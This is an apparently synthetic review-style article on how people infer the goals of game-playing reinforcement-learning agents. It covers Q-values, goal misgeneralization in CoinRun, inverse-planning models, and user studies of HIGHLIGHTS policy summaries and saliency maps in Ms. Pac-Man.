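# What People Believe a Game-Playing AI Is Trying to Do: Mental Models of Reinforcement-Learning Agents

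## What an agent's goal is, and how a viewer's picture of it is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, a fixed rule awards or deducts points, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more points over time. Video games suit this method because they already keep score. For more than a decade, researchers have used games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, as a standard testing ground. The trained agent is usually a neural network that turns screen images into joystick moves, and it contains no written statement of its purpose. People who watch an agent play still tend to describe it as they would a human player, saying that it is hunting the ghosts, is scared, or hasn't noticed the bonus. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to give people better grounds for such descriptions,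 mostly by adding explanations to the footage. A smaller number of them test whether the descriptions are right.

### One move in Ms. Pac-Man

The player in Ms. Pac-Man steers a character through a maze of pills while ghosts chase it. A few larger "power pills" turn the ghosts blue, and the character can then eat the ghosts too.

An agent starts each turn with an observation. The Arcade Learning Environment, the usual software for running Atari games in research, can supply the same 210-by-160-pixel colour image that a human player sees, according to Farama's documentation, but the network often gets a simpler version. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) cropped the image to the playing field, turned it grey, shrank it and gave the network the latest four frames together, since a single frame does not show which way a ghost is moving. Their agents could then choose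 from five actions: up, down, left, right and nothing.

After each action, the agent receives a reward, then a new observation, and the loop starts again. The reward is a number set by a rule called the reward function. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) started with a reward function that gave 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill, 20, 40, 80 and 160 for successive blue ghosts eaten, and minus 10 for dying. The policy is the trained rule that maps each observation to an action.

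Many agents choose by Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

Here s is the current state of the game, a is the action, r₁, r₂, ... are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. If the agent turns left, it eats an ordinary pill at once and then nothing, so turning left is worth 1. If it turns right, it eats nothing for four steps and then a power pill with a reward of 5 on the fifth, so turning right is worth 5 × 0.9⁴, or about 3.3. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value turns right. A viewer who cannot see these values sees the agent pass up a pill right beside it and has to guess why.

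### Three things called "the goal"

The word "goal" has conflicting meanings in reinforcement learning, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes. An agent's goal may mean the reward function used to train it, the outcome its policy brings about in new situations, or the purpose a viewer ascribes to it.

Treating the training reward as the goal has a precedent in the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field. It says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected running total of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) highlights one of these conditions, that any two outcomes must be comparable, and interprets the hypothesis as a claim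 about goals a designer might conceive. On that reading, the hypothesis concerns what a designer can write down and leaves open what a trained network ends up doing.

Even when training goes well, the numbers in the reward function are a poor guide to how an agent plays. Septon and colleagues found that an agent trained on their unweighted rewards concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze holds so many of them, although each one earned the smallest reward. A viewer who knew only the point values would probably have guessed that the agent preferred the ghosts. To decide what their agents preferred, the researchers watched the Q-values and the play over several full games before they ran their experiment.

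In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish the "intended objective", which is the training reward, from the "behavioral objective", which is the reward a policy appears to maximise once something about the game has changed. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same points throughout training, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. *CoinRun* (2023) describes this condition as one in which the agent behaves as a maximiser of some other reward R′ in both the old and the new levels, but as a maximiser of the true reward R only in the old ones.

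A goal reading is a viewer's statement of what the agent is trying to do. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) observe that people tend to ascribe intentions to autonomous agents as they do to humans. Footage often fits more than one intention. In a Ms. Pac-Man example from Huber and colleagues, the character does not take the fastest path to a pill in the corner, which could mean that the agent is avoiding a ghost or that its network has failed to learn the short route.

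Langosco and colleagues infer an agent's objective from its play with Bayes' rule, which helps to show why such ties are hard to break:

P(reward | play) ∝ P(play | reward) × P(reward)

The probability of a candidate reward, given the play, is proportional to how likely the play would be under that reward, times how plausible the reward was beforehand (its prior). If two candidates make the play equally likely, their relative probability depends only on their priors. Anyone doing this calculation has to state the priors explicitly. A viewer's prior is presumably something like what they would be trying to do if they were playing the game themselves.

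To score a viewer's guess about an agent's goal, researchers need a correct answer to compare it with. They use the training reward, which they know because they wrote it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) call it an "objective ground truth" in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL means explainable reinforcement learning). To establish a behavioral objective, researchers would have to build altered versions of the game, and the result would still be an inference. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to find out.

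Scoring viewers against the training reward is convenient, but when an agent's behavior doesn't match that reward, the method penalizes a viewer who describes the play accurately and credits one who guesses the designer's intention. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that their agents occasionally made moves that looked poor to a human who knew the goal. The mismatch is probably milder in these studies than in CoinRun, because viewers mostly watch an agent in the game it trained on, but a score against the training reward would not reveal it.

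### Mental models and the questions that probe them

A person's belief about an agent's goal is one part of their mental model of the agent, which also covers what they think it notices and how it will react. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) uses Donald Norman and Dedra Gentner's definition of mental models as "internal representations that people build based on their experiences in the real world." The paper adds that a good mental model enables a person to understand a system's behaviour, and a very good one enables them to predict it.

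Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they ask people questions and infer the model from their answers. The sample questions below are paraphrased, except for wording in quotation marks.

| Task for the viewer | Sample question | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Which object will the agent attack next, and why? (Anderson and colleagues) | The agent's actual move |
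| Describe the agent's method | "Please describe the steps in the agent's approach or method" (Anderson and colleagues) | A rubric written by the researchers |
| Spot a flawed agent | Which of these agents does not see one of the objects in the game? (a task described by Huber and colleagues) | The defect the researchers built in |
| Choose the goal from a list | Is the agent out to eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life? (Towers and colleagues) | The training reward |
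| Rate one's own confidence or understanding | "How well did the explanation help you understand the agent's goal?" (Towers and colleagues) | None |

Predicting the agent's next action is the easiest measure to score. Anderson and colleagues stopped a small strategy game at 14 decision points and had participants predict which of four quadrants the agent would attack before they saw its move. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports an earlier Pac-Man experiment with a similar task. This measure is limited because agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions on the way to a goal, as Gyevnar and Towers point out, and some of those actions are easy to guess. In a maze corridor, for example, the agent can go only two ways, so a viewer can predict its next move correctly without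 knowing its goal.

An open description gets closer to the mental model itself, but marking it takes a lot of judgement. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, two researchers sorted a fifth of the answers under 18 codes and reached more than 80% agreement, then one of them coded the rest. Answers received 25% of the marks for each of four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score. They gained a little extra for finer points and lost a little for errors, such as the claim that the agent tried to preserve its own health. The rubric can only be as good as the researchers' understanding of their agent, but here they had built both the game and the agent and could look up the Q-values.

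The flawed-agent task comes from Matthew Olson and colleagues, who used the Atari game Space Invaders. They trained one normal agent and one that could not see a particular object, then gave users counterfactual images, which are altered screens on which the agent would have acted differently. Users could tell the two agents apart. Huber and colleagues object that this takes little understanding of strategy, because if one object never changes in the altered images while the others often do, users can infer that the agent is ignoring it. Finding a blind spot is useful for debugging, but it doesn't show that users know what the agent is trying to do.

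To make a goal list, researchers train several agents on the same game with different reward functions and describe each reward in plain language. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a miniature Pac-Man with two goals, "eat" and "hunt", and explained both to participants before a series of 20 questions. Towers and colleagues used four goals, including "lose a life", which viewers will get wrong if they assume that the agent plays as a sensible human would. A list makes the task easier than real life because viewers only have to recognise the right goal, not think of it themselves. They also cannot report an interpretation that the researchers left out.

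### Why a confident viewer proves little

Self-ratings of understanding are common and easy to collect, but they don't measure whether the person is right. Someone with a coherent but false account of the agent can sincerely report complete understanding and give the same rating as someone whose account is correct. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers studying explanations in general have to find out whether an explanation is useful, not only whether people believe it is. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings may shift with the wording of the question and the make-up of the group. Towers and colleagues later compared ratings with accuracy and found at best a weak relation between them.

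Gyevnar and Towers would keep the ratings as a supplement, because they help to show whether people would adopt an explanation and because comparing them with accuracy can expose viewers who are confidently wrong. But they want evaluation to centre on "actionability", the ability of an explanation to change what people do. They call a measure "objective" if it is based on observable human behaviour. Besides questions about the agent's next action and its goal, they propose asking participants what its next sub-goal is and what would have to change in the scene for it to act differently. In their example game, a soldier guards a villager from skeletons, and a participant might be asked whether the soldier would still make the same move if the nearest skeleton were gone. Sub-goals suit long games better than single moves do, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's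 "true" sub-goal, so researchers might have to label the scenes by hand. They also suggest timing the answers, which is easy but gives very noisy data.

The paper's most practical advice is to include a group that gets no explanation, because without one, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. The paper is a proposal illustrated with invented scenarios and reports no experiment of its own.

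Most work in the field includes no user study, and so uses none of these measures. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they sampled for their 2022 survey, and in 16 of 74 for the 2024 journal version, a count that Towers and colleagues cite. A separate survey with the same main title, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found them in 55 of 238. All three proportions are between a fifth and a quarter, though the samples probably overlap. For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) bases the estimate in its title on a search of more than 18,000 papers, which is hard to compare with a hand-picked sample. Counts of user studies also don't show what the participants had to do. According to Towers and colleagues, only a few papers ask questions with an objective answer, though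 the number is growing.

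## What people infer from watching an agent without explanations

Viewers of plain footage have only the agent's movements and their existing beliefs about games and players to go on, but they often still see a purpose. Since the 1940s, psychologists have shown people short films of simple moving shapes, and adults readily credit the shapes with goals and feelings. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, cite evidence that people do this even when told not to think of the shapes as having minds.

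### Planning in reverse

A person who wants to reach a door works out a route to it. Someone watching that person starts from the route and asks which destination would make sense of it. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning and describe it with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | play) ∝ P(play | goal) × P(goal)

Langosco and colleagues used the same rule to compare candidate rewards, but here it is a theory of how the viewer reasons. P(goal) is the prior, as before, and P(play | goal) is the likelihood of the play given that goal.

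A viewer can't judge the likelihood without some idea of how an agent with a given goal behaves. Baker and colleagues assume that it acts roughly rationally, so it usually takes the cheapest route but sometimes slips:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

An action has a higher value when the expected cost of reaching the goal is lower, and β sets how reliably the agent chooses higher-value actions. If one move is worth 1 unit more than another, an agent with β = 2 picks the better move about 7 times as often as the worse one. With β = 0.5, the ratio is only about 1.65, so an observer can infer much less from the agent's moves about where it is going.

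In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched a small circle move through a maze towards one of three places, marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each destination was. While the circle was on the shortest route to both A and B, people rated the two about equally, but once it stepped towards one of them, they clearly favoured that one. Some mazes had a gap in the central wall. If the circle went around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated B as less likely early on, since a circle heading for B would have taken the short cut. They did not draw this conclusion from the same movement when the wall was solid.

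The researchers then compared people's answers with the predictions of four models, each based on a different assumption about goals. In the second experiment, another 16 people judged what the goal had been at an earlier point on a path they had already seen. In the third, 23 people predicted the circle's route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers.

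| Assumption about the goal | Judging during the path | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed destination | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The destination can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There can be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the circle last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No single assumption explains people's inferences in every case. People allowed for a change of mind when they judged one path, but they expected a detour to recur once they had seen several paths make it. Baker and colleagues warn that this flexibility lets a viewer explain any path by adding enough stops along the way. In their account, a more complicated goal starts with a lower prior, so only a large or repeated detour makes it a likely explanation.

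The rule in the last row of the table uses only the agent's latest move. In the first experiment it did almost as well as the best model, failing mainly on a small set of trials where the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier path was clear. On most footage, then, careful inference gives the same answer as a glance at the agent's heading. The correlations also use ratings averaged across participants, so they don't show that any one person reasons this way.

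Participants in these experiments also had an easier task than people watching an agent play a game. The instructions described the circles as intelligent aliens, and in the first two experiments the possible goals were marked on the screen. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes first have to work out whether a moving object is pursuing a goal. Whether a trained network is pursuing one is an open question, and observers get no list of possible goals.

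### Dots along the walls

A viewer can reason correctly and still be unable to tell what an agent is trying to do. Suppose an agent moves through a maze where dots always lie along the walls, and it stays close to the walls and eats the dots. A viewer considers two goals, "eats dots" and "follows walls", and gives them prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, because dots in a maze are usually there to be eaten.

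In an ordinary game, both goals lead to the same play. The likelihoods are equal and cancel out, so the odds in favour of "eats dots" start at 9 to 1 and are still 9 to 1 after a thousand games. The viewer may well feel surer by then, even though the extra games don't support one goal over the other.

Now someone places dots in the middle of the maze. The agent keeps to the walls and leaves the new dots uneaten. Say that a dot-eater would play like this with probability 0.05 and a wall-follower with probability 0.95. Then:

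P(eats dots | play) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

After one game, "eats dots" has gone from the more likely hypothesis to the less likely one. A second game with the same result would lower its probability to about 0.02. Langosco and colleagues ran a real test of this kind when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.05, which reflects how competent the viewer thinks the agent is. If the viewer instead thinks a dot-eater would miss the middle dots 40% of the time, the probability of "eats dots" only falls to about 0.79. Allowing for mistakes is reasonable, since trained agents make many of them, but a viewer who allows for enough mistakes can keep believing almost any interpretation.

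A viewer who never considers "follows walls" as a possible goal is worse off, because they have in effect given it a prior of zero, which no footage can raise. They may notice the agent playing oddly, but they would have to think of that goal themselves.

### Where the prior comes from

Much of what people assume about a video game before playing it comes from what its objects look like. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on this prior knowledge. The participants played the games themselves, so the results apply only indirectly to people who watch an agent.

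The researchers built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They recruited 120 people online for each version and told them to finish quickly, but didn't tell them the goal. With ordinary graphics, players took 1.8 minutes on average and died 3.3 times. The researchers then changed the graphics but kept the layout, rules and shortest path the same.

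The average time rose to 4.3 minutes when plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable objects, and to 6.1 minutes when the objects had misleading appearances, such as an enemy drawn as coins and ladders drawn as fire. It rose to 7.7 minutes when decoy blocks hid where the objects were. In a version that combined these kinds of masking, players needed 20 minutes and died 40 times on average, and many gave up. Knowing that a distinct object is worth visiting seems to matter even more than knowing what the object is.

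Finishing times depend on more than knowing the goal, though, because a player who knows it will still be slow if they can't recognise a spike. The order in which players reached the objects is better evidence about goals. Nearly everyone got to the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did in the version with plain blocks. Most players had evidently worked out the goal by recognising a key and a door.

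This knowledge can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found the rewards. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward. If the same people had watched an agent wander around the empty space, they might well have thought it was lost.

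An agent that learns from scratch has no such expectations. The researchers trained one on versions of a smaller game, and it learned about equally fast whether or not the objects were recognisable. Learning slowed only when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, and then it took nearly twice as long. Where a viewer sees a key, the agent receives a patch of pixels that training may or may not have linked to a reward.

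Dubey and colleagues also mention a belief they did not test, that moving up and to the right usually means progress in a game. A viewer with this belief would not think an agent that simply runs right is strange.

### What experienced players look for

Viewers can only reason from the play they notice, and they miss a lot of it in a busy game. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, studied 20 students who had each spent at least 10 hours playing StarCraft, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight each other's armies. The students worked in pairs to watch and discuss a 16-minute replay, which they could pause, rewind and explore.

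The researchers told participants that one player was an AI with some flaws, but both players were human professionals because the team couldn't find an AI that played well enough. Participants generally believed the story. The study is therefore evidence of what people look for when they think they are watching an AI, but it can't show whether they would interpret a real AI correctly.

The pairs asked each other 202 questions, 148 of them about what was happening or had happened, such as what a player was building. Only 21, about 10%, were about why a player had or hadn't done something. This was surprising because earlier research on other kinds of software had found that people most wanted answers to "why" questions.

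The percentages are less reliable than they look because two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions. Penney and colleagues point out that people may also have held back questions they didn't expect their partner to be able to answer. That would probably affect "why" questions most. But in the two games the researchers checked, professional commentators also spent about half their explanations on what was happening.

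Participants asked about half of their "why" questions when they saw something unexpected or didn't see something they expected. Five of the ten pairs asked none, and two of those five said the play was standard. As in the dots-and-walls problem, play that looks normal gives viewers no reason to question their first interpretation, even though an agent can look normal for the wrong reasons.

Participants also wrote down the decisions they considered critical to the outcome. Of the 228 they recorded, 114 concerned building and 98 concerned fighting, with some counted in more than one category. Eight pairs noted the founding of new bases, which brings in more resources, but only one pair caught all eight times it happened in the replay. The researchers attributed nine of the misses to distractions, eight of which involved fighting or troops that might be about to fight. Some pairs missed a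 new base a minute and a half into the game, when there were only 13 objects to track.

Participants also noted decisions about scouting, or sending units to see what the opponent is doing, early on but almost stopped once the fighting began, even though the players kept scouting and at least one participant had called it critical. A viewer who describes such a player as aggressive may be reporting the part of the game that caught their eye.

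### What viewers say about an agent that is still learning

Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) asked people to interpret a trained agent, which none of the studies just described did. *Can you see how I learn?* reports their two studies, and a 2026 revision describes them in more detail. They were interested in people who teach agents, so they showed the agent at different stages of its training and asked viewers to imagine themselves as its teacher.

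The first study consisted of interviews with nine people, five of them students with some exposure to reinforcement learning. They watched an agent learn FrozenLake, a small grid game in which an elf has to cross a frozen lake without falling into the holes, and said aloud what they thought was going on. Some saw two full-length videos, and others saw the same material as six short clips. Those who saw the clips made about three times as many statements.

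The interviews produced 264 statements. The researchers grouped similar ones into four themes, which covered 127 of the statements. Most of the rest described the game or were about other things, such as the agent's feelings or what it could see. The second study kept the four themes and divided each further.

| Theme | Statements in the interviews | Kinds of answer in the second study |
|---|---|---|
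| Goals | 23 | Complete the task; do it well; learn about the surroundings; no goal |
| Knowledge | 36 | What the task is; how to do it; what the surroundings are like; too little knowledge |
| Decision making | 50 | Undirected; based on experience; based on expected outcomes; no decisions |
| Learning mechanisms | 18 | Exploring; feedback; reasoning; no learning |

Fewer than a tenth of the statements were about goals. One participant thought the agent was looking for the quickest way through. Another said it was trying to avoid the ice, although the elf walks on ice. Another inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, but Hilpert and colleagues note that the reward did not encode safety.

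A viewer who infers that the agent's goal is to avoid holes is wrong about the training reward, but the inference is more defensible as a description of the agent's behaviour. In the standard version of FrozenLake, falling into a hole ends the attempt without a reward, so an agent that learns to collect the reward also learns to avoid holes.

The interview questions encouraged this kind of language. One was "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?", which is hard to answer without assuming the agent has something like a mind. Hilpert and colleagues recognise that this wording and the human-looking elf may have influenced the answers.

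For the second study, the researchers replaced the elf with robots. They recruited 35 people online and excluded one for inattentive answers. One task used a modified FrozenLake in which a cleaning robot picks up dirt, avoids vases and finds the exit. In the other, a robot arm, controlled by a neural network rather than a table of values, pushes a box of medicine across a table to a target. Participants watched three clips of each task, from early, middle and late in training. Each person gave four written answers per clip, for a total of 816, which the researchers divided into 1,105 statements.

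When shown clips from early in training, viewers said that the robot was trying to learn about its surroundings or that it didn't know enough yet. Both kinds of answer had almost disappeared by the last clips. Viewers also rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner at first and the arm as the faster one later, which matched the rewards the two agents were collecting. So people can tell from footage that an agent is improving, at least in simple tasks like these.

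Some viewers denied that the robot had a goal. One wrote, "I'm not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind." Hilpert and colleagues chart these answers across the three phases but don't discuss whether they became rarer. The researchers had told everyone the robot's objectives and rewards before the clips began, yet these viewers still didn't see those objectives in its play. For a clip from early in training, when an agent has learned very little, saying that it has no goal may be the most accurate answer.

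Because viewers had been briefed on the task, the study can't show how well people identify goals. An answer such as "find the dirt and clean it" could have come from the footage or the instructions. The goals that viewers added are more revealing. Some said that the robot wanted to work efficiently, or to place the medicine safely for the patient. The arm earned points for moving the box closer to the target and a large bonus for delivering it, but nothing for safety. The patient, though, came from the researchers' story about the task.

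Hilpert and colleagues also did not measure whether independent coders would sort the statements in the same way, which they suggest as a next step. The four themes usefully describe how people talk about a learning agent, but the study did not test whether what people say about its goal is correct. Testing that would have required not telling participants what the agent was rewarded for.

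## How the choice of clips changes what viewers believe

An agent can play for longer than anyone wants to watch, so viewers usually see a few clips picked by a person or a program. Researchers call a set of clips meant to represent an agent's behaviour a policy summary. The simplest ways to make one are to show the opening of a game or to pick moments at random. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) proposed showing the moments when the agent's choice of move matters most.

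### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs while the agent plays a number of games, 50 in the original experiments. It gives each state s an importance score based on the agent's Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The algorithm scores each state by subtracting the Q-value of the worst action from that of the best. A large gap means that, by the agent's estimate, a wrong move would greatly reduce its future reward. The algorithm keeps a list of the highest-scoring states so far, up to five in the experiments. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one if its score is higher. Each state on the list becomes a clip of 40 consecutive states, ending 10 after the important one, so that viewers see what led up to it.

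If a game keeps producing the same kind of crisis, the list may fill up with near-copies. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (for diversity) compares each new state only with the most similar one already on the list. If the new state scores higher, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, the variant discards it.

The table shows three invented moments from Ms. Pac-Man, in the order the agent meets them. The summary has room for two clips. The four middle columns are Q-values.

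| State | Up | Left | Right | Down | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a pill to the left, no ghosts nearby | 27 | 30 | 27 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| B: a ghost close behind, coming from below | 40 | 39 | 38 | 5 | 35 | 1 |
| C: the same place later, the ghost slightly further off | 38 | 37 | 36 | 8 | 30 | 1 |

States A and B fill the two places. When C appears, HIGHLIGHTS compares C's score of 30 with the lowest score on the list, A's 4, and replaces A with C, so the viewer sees two escapes from a ghost. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares C with B and discards C because 30 is less than B's 35, so the viewer sees one escape and one quiet stretch of pill-eating.

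### What the selection favours and hides

In Ms. Pac-Man, the highest-scoring states tend to involve a nearby ghost or a chance to eat a power pill or a ghost. Routine play scores low even if it fills most of the game and earns most of the reward. Someone who saw Septon and colleagues' pill-eating agent only in its narrowest escapes could easily conclude that it was mainly interested in ghosts. Penney and colleagues' participants already paid more attention to fighting than to quieter decisions, and clips chosen this way would probably add to that bias.

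The clips also don't show how often each event happens. Some of Amir and Amir's participants based their judgement on a single event, such as the character getting caught, without knowing whether it happened in every game or only one in fifty. Amir and Amir want summaries to show how likely each situation is, so that viewers don't give one event too much weight.

Mistakes in the agent's Q-values also affect which clips are chosen. Suppose an agent has not learned that ghosts are dangerous. Near a ghost, it gives all four moves about the same value, so the gap is small and viewers may never see the clip that would expose the flaw. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak agent's scores may miss states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents.

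No method of selecting clips can help viewers tell two possible goals apart if the agent is never in a situation where those goals would lead to different behavior. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, any clip of a successful run fits both "get the coin" and "go right".

### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents with the score hidden and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The task measures how well people judge an agent's skill, which they could do without knowing the agent's goal.

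In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. An odds ratio of 2.4 would raise a 60% success rate to about 78%. The opening clips were most misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest pair. Participants often described the strongest agent's play as risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that this agent took more risks early in the game.

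A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It clearly beat the basic version only for the two weaker agents, the hardest pair to tell apart (odds ratio 4.2). Participants often mentioned that the diverse clips showed the weakest agent getting caught.

Better judgement did not always bring more confidence. For one pair in the first experiment, people did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no surer of their answers. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

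### Three agents with different rewards

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* to study what viewers think an agent is trying to do. They trained three neural-network agents on the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. The regular agent earned reward based on the game's score. The power-pill agent earned reward only for power pills. The fear-ghosts agent earned the regular reward but received a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

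Huber and colleagues had to change the importance score to use the gap between the best and second-best actions. Amir and Amir's agents had at most four moves, but Huber's had nine joystick actions, some of them interchangeable, and two of the three agents were strongly biased against certain actions. The Q-value of an action that an agent has rarely tried can be arbitrarily low, so the worst value is uninformative.

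With the new score, viewers see moments with one clearly best move, rather than the moments with one terrible move that the original score picks out. In the invented example, state A now scores highest because the character in B has three good ways to escape. The new score can be close to zero even in a dangerous situation if two interchangeable actions would both save the character. The study did not compare the two scores' effects on viewers.

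The researchers recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and two saw "likelihood-based" clips, which the researchers drew at random so that common situations were more likely to appear. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, which highlighted in green the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's decision. Every summary had five clips, each with 10 states before and after the selected one. At the video's frame rate, a whole summary showed roughly 14 seconds of play from a recording of about 22 minutes.

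Participants first described each agent's strategy and chose, from a list of six objects, up to three that mattered most to it. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which should play for them. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score. They also rated their satisfaction with the videos.

| Measure | Random clips | Random clips with saliency | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency |
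|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the important objects (total score) | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Choosing the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction when describing strategies (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

The researchers measured effect sizes with the rank-biserial correlation. It compares every member of one group with every member of the other, and equals the share of pairs in which the first person scores higher minus the share in which the second does. For picking objects, the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was 0.34 without saliency maps and 0.58 with them. If there were no ties, 0.58 would mean that the person who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips scored higher in about 79% of the pairs.

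The effect on choosing the better agent was smaller, at 0.30 without saliency maps and a non-significant 0.13 with them. The effect on satisfaction with the strategy task was 0.29 without the maps and 0.27 with them. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips also identified the agents' specific goals more often, both when they picked objects and when they answered in their own words.

Some of this advantage may come from the answer key, which two of the researchers wrote before the study. In their written descriptions, viewers got no points for saying that any of the three agents ate ordinary pills, but they got points for saying that two of the agents turned ghosts blue and ate them. If the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips showed more ghosts being turned blue and eaten, they would have steered viewers towards higher-scoring answers. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet establish such an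 agent's true reasoning, and that they used the agents' different rewards as an approximation.

The group with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and no saliency maps was also slightly more confident about its analysis and spent less time on it. Its members gave more unjustified reasons for their answers than any other group did. This pattern did not recur when they compared agents, so it may be due to chance.

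### Why the saliency maps added little

Saliency maps did not significantly improve any measure. The two most promising results were a higher rate of choosing the better agent from random clips (65%, up from 54%; p = 0.062) and higher average scores for written descriptions among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (2.13, up from 1.50; p = 0.088, effect size 0.195). Both p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement, so the evidence is weaker than it seems.

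One-sided tests for a benefit also can't detect harm. Among people who saw random clips, those with saliency maps scored half as well at picking objects as those without. The reported p-value of 0.965 implies that a test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.035. This result is weak evidence that the maps misled people, because it came from one of 17 tests and nobody had predicted it, but it gives no reason to think the maps helped.

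Huber and colleagues offer several reasons for the disappointing results. Most participants didn't mention the highlighting when they justified their answers, and some complained that it was hard to see or not useful. The highlighting also changed as the video played, whereas earlier studies had used still images. Finally, the researchers found that the highlighting hardly depended on which action the agent was choosing.

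The maps were also hard to interpret. In pilot studies, an agent's highlighting was spread across the screen because it had not yet learned what was important, but some people thought the agent was good because it seemed to be considering more information. The 19 participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research seemed to benefit from the maps when comparing agents, but each group had only four or five of them, so the evidence is weak.

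Participants who saw the saliency maps were more likely to note that the agents relied on the area around the character. All three agents did, so noticing this could not help anyone tell their goals apart. Huber and colleagues conclude that clips are better for conveying an agent's goals and saliency maps for conveying what it attends to. They also point out that any study of saliency maps must choose which moments to show, and that this choice may affect the results more than the maps do.

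### Summaries in words, and clips chosen for the viewer

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV has since become a standard for comparison. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) compared it with summaries written by a large language model. They recorded 50 games per agent, converted each agent's observations and actions into text, and had GPT-4 Turbo describe the patterns. They tested people on a game in which an agent has to unlock a door. One agent could see everything in front of it, another could see only a small area, and a third moved at random.

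Of the 192 participants in the analysis, 75.5% thought the written summary was better for understanding the agent's behaviour (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026, *From Actions to Words*). But when participants had to match a summary to one of three short videos, neither kind of summary made them significantly more accurate for any agent. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were still significantly more confident.

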